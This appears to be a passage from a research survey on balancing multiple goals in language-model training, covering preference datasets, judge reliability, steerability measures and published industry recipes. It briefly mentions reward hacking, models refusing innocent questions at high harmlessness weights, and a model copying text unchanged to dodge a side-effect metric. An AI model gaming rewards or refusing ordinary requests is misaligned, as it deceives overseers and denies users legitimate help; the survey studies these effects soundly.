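MATO takes about three times as long per token as a single model, and RMOD about ten times as long. On Gemma-2-2b-it, Son and colleagues measured 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens for RMOD, compared with 0.32 for a single ordinary response. Nearly all of that time goes to sampling and scoring 16 candidates, since the same search with fixed weights took 3.14 seconds. A model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses took 0.32 seconds and had a win rate of 57.9%.

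Luo and colleagues also report 131 hours of training for MOD and 3.4 hours for RiC. That comparison exaggerates the advantage of conditioning, because RiC uses supervised fine-tuning while MOD's specialists normally use reinforcement learning, which is much slower. In the COS-DPO experiments, two specialists took twice as long to train as one conditioned model, as expected when each model takes equally long.

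Specialists are easier to extend, since a new goal requires one more model and leaves the others unchanged. A conditioned model has to learn the new goal and its trade-offs with all the old ones. But a conditioned model can serve users with different weights at the same time, while rewarded soups need a different set of averaged parameters for each weighting.

### Stable but limited?

Xie and colleagues, who developed MI-EPO, compared rewarded soups with two conditioned models. Dispersion again measures how much scores vary at fixed weights, and lower is better.

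| Test | Hypervolume: soups | RiC | MO-ODPO | Dispersion: soups | RiC | MO-ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two goals | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.54 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, two goals | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1.68 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, three goals | 1.82 | 2.00 | 3.12 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

They conclude that averaging gives stable but limited trade-offs. Fixed parameters don't depend on how well a model follows an instruction about weights, but a linear average can't represent the best policies in between. Averaging is clearly more stable than RiC, but it is more stable than MO-ODPO only with three goals.

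Other studies disagree about how limited the range is. Gupta and colleagues found that averaged specialists had a wider range than MO-ODPO but worse compromises, while Lee and colleagues found that soups beat RiC on one dataset and lost to it on the other. These results are compatible if the specialists determine the ends of the range and averaging mainly weakens the compromises between them, since strong specialists would then give a wide range even when the compromises are poor. MOD was designed to improve those compromises, but Xie and colleagues did not test it.

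## Independent evidence: can the goals be told apart and steered?

Weighted methods all depend on scores that distinguish the goals. If the same responses score high on both honesty and helpfulness, shifting weight between the two changes little. The teams that built the main datasets, and researchers who weren't promoting a training method, have measured how separate the goals are and how well language models follow a request to change one of them.

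### How raters scored the goals

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset behind many of the experiments above, including λ-DPO's. The team collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, and collected a response from each. GPT-4 then rated the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score. In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score.

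The definitions of these goals overlap. Cui and colleagues define a helpful response as useful and correct, a truthful one as consistent with the instructions and real-world knowledge, and an honest one as expressing uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a similar honesty rubric, which has raters check whether a response's confidence matches its correctness. Confident answers therefore tend to do well on all three goals if they are correct and badly if they are wrong.

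In NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, human raters score each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The original *HelpSteer* (2023) has about 37,100 responses, each scored by one rater. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues used at least three raters per response because they found that noisy ratings make a reward model less reliable.

Wang and colleagues' first ratings show how hard it is to score qualities separately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, raters agreed at 0.47 on helpfulness and only 0.17 on coherence. The team then clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters, kept the three closest ratings for each response and discarded responses that still divided the raters. Agreement rose to 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence, but the filtering removed about half of the ratings, so some of the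 improvement comes from keeping ratings that agreed. Even after filtering, a weight on coherence would act on a much noisier score than a weight on helpfulness.

### When two goals rank responses alike

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often two goals favour different responses. They took pairs of responses to the same prompt, dropped pairs that tied on either goal, and calculated the share on which the goals disagreed. The table shows this conflict rate between helpfulness and each other HelpSteer attribute, alongside the correlations Wang and colleagues report. The variances follow from Wang and colleagues' standard deviations and correlations.

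| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Correlation, HelpSteer | Conflict rate, HelpSteer | Variance of the score difference, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 2.7% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 6.7% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 20.2% | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 22.6% | 1.36 | 0.06 |

Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 of these pairs with a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on correctness, using the weighted sum of DPO losses. On a pair where both goals prefer the same response, the loss is

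$$-w \log \sigma(d) - (1-w)\log \sigma(d) = -\log \sigma(d),$$

where $d$ is the preferred response's lead in implicit reward. The weight has disappeared. This happens on 973 of the 1,000 pairs, so moving $w$ from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the loss on only 27.

Methods that mix rewards also use the size of the gaps, but changing the weights has little effect when the scores are highly correlated. If one response leads another by 2.0 points on helpfulness and 2.1 on correctness, every weighting gives a lead between 2.0 and 2.1. If it leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on another goal, the weights can produce any gap from 2 to −1. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, the policy moves along the front at a speed proportional to the variance of the difference between the two rewards. By that measure, a change in weights would have almost five times as much effect with helpfulness and verbosity as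 with helpfulness and correctness. In HelpSteer2, the ratio is about 11. These ratios are rough guides, because the formula requires the variance among the policy's own responses to one prompt, and the datasets mix responses to many prompts.

The conflict rate also depends on whether a developer wants more or less of an attribute. A developer who wants short answers would reverse the verbosity scores, raising the rate from 22.6% to 77.4%.

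In UltraFeedback, helpfulness conflicts with instruction following on 16.4% of pairs, with honesty on 18.1% and with truthfulness on 19.2%. In each comparison, more than 80% of pairs therefore have the same order under both goals, which may help explain why λ-DPO's single-goal models performed so similarly.

Some of the remaining conflict may be noise. If two goals were identical and a rater independently got each label wrong 10% of the time, the labels would conflict on 18% of pairs. UltraFeedback's labels could plausibly be that noisy. Cui and colleagues asked three people to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each person about 60% of the time and with their majority verdict 69% of the time, while the people agreed with one another slightly less than 60% of the time. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a separately trained reward model agreed with about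 75% of UltraFeedback's preference orders, and removing mismatched pairs from the datasets improved DPO models on almost all benchmarks. These checks covered overall preferences, so they don't give an error rate for each goal.

A high conflict rate doesn't guarantee useful weights either. On the summary goals where MAESTRO collapsed to a single point, the two reward models that Lee and colleagues used agreed only about as often as chance. When two goals are unrelated, some responses do well on both, and a trained policy can favour those whatever the weights. The weights are useful only if the goals still conflict among the best responses.

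### Errors and hidden choices in the labels

UltraFeedback also contains mistakes. dvilasuero, who works on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that a team browsing the data found responses with very negative critiques but very high overall scores, usually the maximum of 10. The team narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. When they averaged the ratings for the separate goals instead of using the overall score, the preferred response changed for about half the prompts. The known errors can affect only about 3% of the prompts, so most of these changes must have another cause, such as ties or real differences between the two kinds of score.

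Many developers use a version of UltraFeedback that reduces all the ratings to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* tests what these choices reflect by rescoring 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models matched the original order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer trained for safety on other data matched it only 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance. The labels therefore favour helpfulness over safety, at least as that scorer measures it. Reweighting UltraFeedback's four goals can't reliably undo this, because none of them is safety. Cui and colleagues say they did not deliberately add safety-oriented conversations.

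### What judges can tell apart

Most experiments on adjustable weights use reward models or language models to score the results, and often to label the training data too. ArmoRM, which scored results in several of the experiments above, was trained on both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. If those datasets don't clearly separate two goals, ArmoRM may not either, and it may then give a trained model higher scores for repeating the same error.

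Educational researchers call this confusion a halo effect, where a general impression of a piece of work influences the scores for its separate qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of GPT-4o's judgements on Arena-Hard, in which correctness, completeness and style all loaded strongly on one factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81), while safety was largely separate (0.10). This pattern alone doesn't prove a halo effect, because strong models tend to write answers that are more correct, more complete and better written.

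Editing one quality at a time gives a clearer test. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of edit to texts, each aimed at a particular quality, and compared language models' scores before and after. The models confused different criteria.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared this tendency in language models and people. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese student essays on five separate skills. After a statistical model removed the variation explained by essay quality and judge strictness, the remaining scores for different skills still had an average correlation of 0.26. But when language models and trained people rated the same essays on the same traits, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Developers can reduce the problem by asking for each skill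 in a separate request, which cut the correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six cheaper models.

Judges also differed in severity. The 12 models' average scores for the same essays spanned 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, even though each model's scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted the average by up to 133 points. A constant shift affects RMOD and methods that aim for a target score, but not DPO or MODPO.

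The spread of scores affects every method that mixes rewards. On two of four English essay tasks, the models compressed the scale, marking weak essays too generously relative to strong ones. If an honesty judge halves the score gaps between responses, equal weights on helpfulness and honesty act like weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

Random variation adds to these problems. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that a judge's ratings of the same response changed between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that language models agreed better with people on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, where people also agreed more with one another. Even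 the best judge may therefore be least reliable on the goals people find hardest to define.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how large a difference must be for such scores to detect it. On a scale of 0 to 5, the threshold was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in published papers was 0.28, and all 17 of the MT-Bench improvements it examined were too small to detect. Weighted MPO's lead of 0.6 over DPO on Mistral-7B, measured on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, is about 0.3 on the 0-to-5 scale. These thresholds apply to scoring answers one at a time against a rubric, so a judge that directly compares two answers may detect smaller differences.

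### An outside test of MODPO

Tsoi and Dönmez also trained MODPO models on seven pairs of goals, each combining helpfulness with another goal. They used Llama 2 7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback, and trained a separate model for each weighting. They then scored the answers to 400 prompts with ArmoRM.

On HelpSteer, the results largely matched the conflict rates. With helpfulness and correctness, both scores improved at every weight. When helpfulness had a weight of only 0.1, it rose from 0.621 to 0.702, slightly more than correctness, which rose from 0.636 to 0.706. With helpfulness and concision, by contrast, low helpfulness weights produced shorter answers and high ones produced more helpful answers. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that a control for goals like helpfulness and correctness would offer users a false choice, because one model can serve both.

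Although the goals in UltraFeedback rarely conflicted, every model unexpectedly scored worse than the starting model on the goal paired with helpfulness, at every weight. This was partly because of how the models generated text. Their answers ran to as many as 970 words, and in the worst cases more than 95% of the answers repeated a four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a control on repetition, UltraFeedback answers became 59% shorter on average and the scores for both goals rose by 0.10 to 0.15. HelpSteer answers shrank by nearly half, but their scores hardly changed.

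It isn't clear whether the new answers were better or ArmoRM just gives repetitive answers lower scores, because the same model scored both sets. Either way, changing how the system picked words had a larger effect than most changes in weight. Tsoi and Dönmez call a weight "a genuine steering dial" but "not a promise", because its effect depends on the data and the generation settings.

They then tested whether a few trained models could cover the weights in between. They trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared two shortcuts for five new weights with models trained directly at those weights. One shortcut used the nearest existing model, and the other averaged the adapters of the two neighbouring models. The table gives each shortcut's average difference from direct training, on the scales of the two scoring models.

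| Shortcut | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Average of the two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Averaging was better overall, but it did much worse than the directly trained model at a helpfulness weight of 0.9. Averaging differed detectably from direct training in five of the ten comparisons. The neighbouring models were only 0.2 apart in weight, much closer than the single-goal specialists in rewarded soups. All results come from one training run per model.

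### Measuring whether only the requested quality changes

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked general chat models, most with no special training for the task, to rewrite texts to change particular qualities. They then measured both the requested changes and any others. They measured each quality with a formula, so errors by a language-model judge could not affect the main scores.

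Chang and colleagues used four qualities of a text. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates reading difficulty as a US school grade from the length of words and sentences. A formality score depends on the mix of parts of speech, since formal text has more nouns and fewer pronouns. The other two are vocabulary diversity and length in words. The researchers rescaled each quality from 0 to 1, using the range that covers the middle 95% of values in a collection of news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television summaries. For reading difficulty, 0 means grade 2.8 and 1 means grade 12.9. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional goal space.

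The main test had 64 source texts with 32 requests each, or 2,048 in total. Each request named three of the four qualities, for example by asking for a text that was longer, slightly more formal and much easier to read. Chang and colleagues drew the requests evenly from the goal space, so unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" were as likely as common ones. They grouped the requested and actual changes into the same broad bands before scoring them, to avoid penalising models for the vagueness of words like "slightly".

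Write $z_0$ for the position of the source text, $z^*$ for the requested position and $\hat z$ for the position of the rewrite. The requested change is $u = z^* - z_0$ and the actual change is $v = \hat z - z_0$. The measures are

$$\text{steering error} = \|z^* - \hat z\|, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{|(z^* - \hat z)\cdot u|}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|v_\perp\|}{\|v\|},$$

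where $v_\perp$ is the part of the actual change at right angles to the requested one. Steering error is the distance by which the rewrite missed. Miscalibration shows how far it overshot or undershot in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. The side-effects measure, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the sine of the angle between the two changes.

Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.3 harder to read (about three school grades) with no change in formality, but the model makes it 0.2 harder and 0.2 more formal. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.22$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 = 0.33$, because a third of the requested change is missing. The side-effect score is $0.2/0.28 = 0.71$, because the text moved as far in formality as in difficulty.

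### Large side effects, even in strong models

The tests covered Llama 3, GPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, with GPT-4.1 and o3-mini among the newest. Median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for picking random levels. Larger models judged the size of a change better. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Side effects were hardly smaller in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median, 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the requested and actual changes. A random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91.

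The models tended to change qualities together. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder text without mentioning formality, it usually made the text more formal as well. Its steering error was 0.404 for requests to change difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to change them in opposite directions, so users who want an unusual combination get worse results.

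Better prompts did little to reduce side effects. Chang and colleagues tried giving the model detailed editing instructions, asking it to plan its edits, and telling it to change nothing else. When the prompt included added instructions but not the order to change nothing else, Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Its side effects remained severe under every prompt.

Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.404, lower than every model with a single attempt. The models can therefore write suitable texts, but they rarely do so in a single attempt. Each further doubling of attempts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. This approach also requires scoring each attempt reliably, which is easy for word counts but much harder for honesty.

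### What training fixed

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using steering error as the penalty. They tested only reading difficulty and formality, and each request called for a change in just one of them. The table gives averages on new texts. This task is simpler than the main test, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
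|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error cut it by 60% but did not reduce side effects. The original model had an unfair advantage on side effects because it copied the source text unchanged for 13% of the requests, which avoids any unwanted change, while the trained model never did this. Training on only one part of the error made the other part worse, so a developer who rewards the requested change without measuring anything else should expect side effects to grow.

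The trained model also handled requests to change both qualities, a kind of request it had not seen in training. Average side effects rose from 0.216 before training to 0.322 after it for changes in the same direction, and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for changes in opposite directions, which are harder. The gap between the two therefore narrowed mainly because same-direction requests got worse. Chang and colleagues nonetheless take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the qualities more independently.

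Formulas have their own weaknesses. In one example, the trained model made a news report less formal by adding filler such as "totally". This raised the average sentence length from 23 words to 33 and the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6, although many readers would not find the chatty version harder. When a language model compared the originals with the rewrites, it agreed with the formulas on 84% of pairs for length, 73% for difficulty and formality, and 67% for vocabulary diversity. Readers might therefore not notice some of the measured side effects, or might describe them differently.

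### Newer tests and numerical instructions

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal state as it writes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening behaviour A might strengthen B, while strengthening B weakened A. But in Lu and Jiang's formula for a small training step on weighted rewards, the effect of one reward on another is the same in both directions because it depends on their covariance. Results from activation steering therefore may not carry over to training on weighted rewards.

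*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines 11 kinds of side effect into one score for Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Weighting them equally is arbitrary, so the study recalculates the score with a million random weightings to check whether prompting still offers a trade-off that no other method beats. The same check would also be useful for other averages, such as STAGE's average of 16 benchmark scores, where two tests produced most of the lead.

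Few independent tests use numerical weights in a prompt. Chang and colleagues tried something similar, making requests on a scale of 1 to 10, and saw only minor improvements. However, their numbers set a target level for each quality rather than weighting one goal against another.

*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), which proposes its own method, puts weights in the prompt and instructs the model to maximise a weighted sum of helpfulness and verbosity. A judge sees the same weights and picks the response that fits them better, but any factually wrong, unsafe or misleading response must lose regardless of verbosity. This design can show that one response suits a user better than another, but it doesn't show that a model changes its behaviour when the weights change, because a response could win at several settings by being more accurate. A direct test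 would generate responses from one model at different settings, hide the settings and ask raters which response was more helpful and which was longer.

### What carries over to models trained on weights

The audits of chat models apply only partly to a model such as MAESTRO or MO-ODPO. Most of the models that Chang and colleagues tested had never trained on their scale of qualities, while a weight-conditioned model trains on thousands of examples of what its weights mean. Training sharply reduced steering error in their experiment, so an untrained model's high error doesn't predict the error of a trained one. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its figures aren't reliable estimates for the strongest models of late 2026.

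The findings about side effects are more relevant because the side effects persisted after training, but the term needs a different definition when goals are weighted. If a user asks for harder text and gets more formal text, the added formality is a side effect. But a user who moves weight from helpfulness to harmlessness has accepted some loss of helpfulness, so that loss isn't a side effect. With weighted goals, a side effect would be a change in something the weights don't cover, such as length or tone, or a loss of helpfulness that brings no gain in harmlessness, such as the refusals of innocent questions that Lee and colleagues found at high harmlessness weights.

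## Published training recipes and products: how several goals are handled in practice

A developer who releases a model has to choose some balance between goals, and several have published how they did it. Their technical reports are good evidence of what they chose but much weaker evidence about the methods they left out, since the reports test only a few alternatives and a team may pick a method because its software already supports it.

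### From rankings to pairs

For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained its reward model on every pair from each ranking of four to nine responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because a response from a list of nine could appear in eight separate updates. The researchers therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses:

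$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The sum runs over all pairs in a ranking of $K$ responses. Because of the division, a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four. The reward model also needs to process each response only once, so a ranking of nine takes nine passes through the network instead of one for each pair.

Open recipes that use DPO often keep much less of the list. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They averaged each response's ratings, took the one with the highest mean as the preferred response, and drew the rejected response at random from the other three. They did not always reject the lowest-scoring response because they wanted more variety and a harder training task.

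*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, reduces ratings to a single pair in almost the same way, using newer models. GPT-4o rates four responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating becomes the preferred one, and the rejected one is chosen at random from those with a lower mean.

Averaging the ratings is a weighted sum with equal weights, applied before training starts. Among the cover letters from the background section, B has the highest mean and becomes the preferred response. If the rejected response drawn at random is A, the pair trains the model to favour honesty at the expense of helpfulness. Drawing C does the reverse, and D is worse than B on both goals. The pair doesn't include the ratings for each goal, so a developer who later wants different weights has to go back to the original ratings.

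The Tülu team also tested whether more pairs from the same prompts would help. They expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, nearly all of the six possible pairs per prompt. Average performance stayed about the same, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues had found a large gain from using all pairs, but they had twice as many responses per prompt. Adding new prompts did improve the Tülu models, which gave the team some experimental support for focusing on them.

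Their choice of loss has less support. On an early version of the model, length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-probability by the response's length, reached an average score of 57.3, compared with 55.2 for ordinary DPO and 55.7 before preference training. But the team reports six settings for length-normalised DPO, with scores from 46.8 to 57.3, and only one for ordinary DPO. The comparison also covers SimPO and PPO but no listwise loss, so it can't show whether a listwise loss would have done better.

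For the reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the same institute built pairs without rating any responses, because rating works best with responses from a varied pool of models and few open reasoning models were available. The preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Further fine-tuning on the stronger model's responses alone made Olmo worse, but DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter version's average score from 70.1 to 72.7. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.1, compared with 71.9 without the DPO stage. These results come from single runs. The version of Olmo 3 without extended reasoning also uses pairs chosen by a language-model judge, and the team found that the two kinds of pair complement each other.

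### Rules and weights for combining rewards

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict, which may confuse a single model. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule that combines them. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

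Meta then rescales this score and subtracts the usual KL penalty. Suppose a response to an ordinary gardening question has a helpfulness score of 0.9. If its safety score is 0.16, the combined score is 0.9, but if its safety score is 0.14, the combined score is 0.14. On ordinary prompts, raising the safety score further above the threshold doesn't change the combined score. On risky prompts, the helpfulness score has no effect.

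Unlike a weighted sum, this rule doesn't let a very helpful answer make up for being unsafe. It resembles MOPO's minimum levels, except that it applies to each response instead of to the policy's average. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The rule therefore depends heavily on tagging risky prompts correctly.

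NVIDIA has used a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the five HelpSteer2 attributes, then combined three of them:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

They generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, an easy contrast of the kind Tunstall and colleagues had avoided. They chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a test for reward models. The weights therefore reflect general quality as RewardBench measures it, not the preferences of any particular user.

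Coherence also has less influence than its weight suggests. It has 24% of the total weight, but human ratings of it vary only about half as much as ratings of the other two attributes. If the reward model's scores vary in the same way, coherence has about 14% of the influence.

NVIDIA also changed the loss to use the size of the gap in quality between two responses. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes two problems with DPO. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, even when the preferred one was good, and DPO kept pushing down rejected responses that were only slightly worse. To address the first problem, NVIDIA added an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response.

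For the second, they developed Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Its loss is lowest when the gap between the implicit rewards equals the gap between the reward model's scores times a constant, which NVIDIA set to 1. If the reward model scores two responses 0.2 points apart, the target is a 55% preference for the higher-scoring one, and if they are 3 points apart, the target is 95%. RPO follows Liu and colleagues' advice to use the gaps, but it still trains on pairs.

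NVIDIA ran DPO first and then three rounds of RPO, and the model kept improving. Each round started from the previous round's model, so the gains come from additional training as well as the RPO loss.

### Specialists combined into one model

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many more rewards, most of them for capabilities such as coding. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rewards for helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning and instruction following, among others. Some come from running code or checking answers to maths problems. Others come from reward models trained on human feedback, and Google averaged the parameters of these models. Google also used a version of WARP, a method that averages the parameters of trained policies.

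Parameter averaging is therefore used outside research comparisons, but not necessarily to let users choose between goals. For example, the *Olmo 3* team averaged two fine-tuned checkpoints of its reasoning model that were trained with different learning rates, whereas rewarded soups averages models specialised for different goals.

NVIDIA's approach to combining tasks changed within a year. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on all tasks at once was more stable than training in separate stages and less prone to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the first model trained this way. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps the joint stage but adds a separate stage for software engineering, where each attempt takes much longer, and a final stage for RLHF.

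By June 2026, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) had added distillation from several specialist models, called teachers. In the same month, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described how DeepSeek had replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from specialists.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, explains how this works. The model in training, the student, writes a response to a prompt. The teacher responsible for that kind of prompt then computes the probability it would have given each token. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates higher than the student does, and lowers the others, with a strength of

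$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}.$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the strength is 1.39. Where the two agree, it is zero. NVIDIA sets the balance between teachers through the share of prompts that each one receives, as a percentage:

| Teacher | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | 35 | – |
| Reasoning | 25 | – |
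| Human preferences in chat | 20 | 30 |
| Using tools on images | 15 | 20 |
| Reasoning about images | – | 20 |
| Video | – | 20 |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5 | 10 |

The team used two stages because some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, while others rose slowly. In the second stage, they sent prompts for agentic tasks and reasoning to the frozen copy, which kept the student from drifting from what it had already learned.

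NVIDIA sends each prompt to a single teacher, so the ideal student copies each teacher on the prompts that teacher receives. These shares affect how quickly and how well the student learns each skill, but they don't define a compromise between two goals within one answer. Weights would define one if two teachers scored every response and training minimised the weighted sum of the student's KL divergences from them. The ideal student would then be the weighted geometric mean from the theory section.

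That kind of compromise arises in the chat teacher, which NVIDIA trains with RLHF. Its reward is the mean of separate scores for each rubric item instead of a single overall score. Equal weighting, which Tunstall and colleagues applied to UltraFeedback in 2023, was still in use three years later. The pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 Super goes from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, specialist training and distillation, with no DPO stage. The Olmo results show that DPO could still be worthwhile in late 2025, so its absence from one pipeline is weak evidence about its value in others.

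Mixing tasks also doesn't remove the trade-offs between them. When the Olmo team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only to follow precise instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its instruction-following score rose. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided that drop. But in the final reinforcement learning stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the MATH benchmark score rose from 86.6 to 93.4 while the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. Someone who wanted the earlier balance would have to use the earlier checkpoint.

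### What users can set

NVIDIA's SteerLM is a clear case of a developer releasing a model with adjustable traits and explaining the mechanism. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, first trained a model to rate responses on seven attributes from 0 to 9, including quality, humour and toxicity. They used it to label existing conversations, then fine-tuned a language model with the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, v),$$

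where $v$ is the list of attribute values. They then generated new responses with quality set to 9, rated those and fine-tuned again. At inference the user chooses $v$, so a game studio that wants a rude character can ask for high toxicity. NVIDIA's documentation likewise explains that the labels steer the model's output.

Unlike λ-DPO, SteerLM gives the policy the user's settings as an input. These settings are target scores, as in Controllable Preference Optimization, not weights. In the main comparison with ChatGPT, Dong and colleagues fixed quality and helpfulness at 9 and all other attributes at 0. SteerLM's 43-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than ChatGPT, which is evidence about its quality, but because the settings were fixed, the comparison doesn't show how well the controls work.

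Wang and colleagues later pointed out that the original SteerLM training does not explicitly make responses match the requested values. Their SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses and trains the model towards the ones whose predicted attributes fit the request. Although the method was designed for user control, their experiments used a single setting to produce one good default, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at the maximum of 4, and complexity and verbosity at 2.

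More recent models let users control how much the model reasons before it answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lets users turn reasoning on or off and limit its length. *DeepSeek-V4* has three levels of effort, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them, with different length penalties and context windows. A length penalty is a weight on brevity, so this comes close to training one model per weighting. Users can choose only among the three levels the developer prepared, and these control effort, not traits such as warmth or honesty.

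Users can also ask for a trait in words. Early versions of Llama 2's chat model tended to stop following an instruction such as "respond succinctly" after a few turns. To fix this, Meta attached an instruction to every user message, let the model generate replies, and then trained it on those conversations with the instruction left only in the first message. Afterwards the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns. It also kept following a request to always answer in haiku, a kind of instruction that was not in the training data.

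A slider for warmth or length in a chat product could work by adding a sentence to a hidden prompt, passing a SteerLM-style label to the model or switching to a different model. Users would see the same slider in each case, so the slider is not evidence that the developer trained a model on goal weights.
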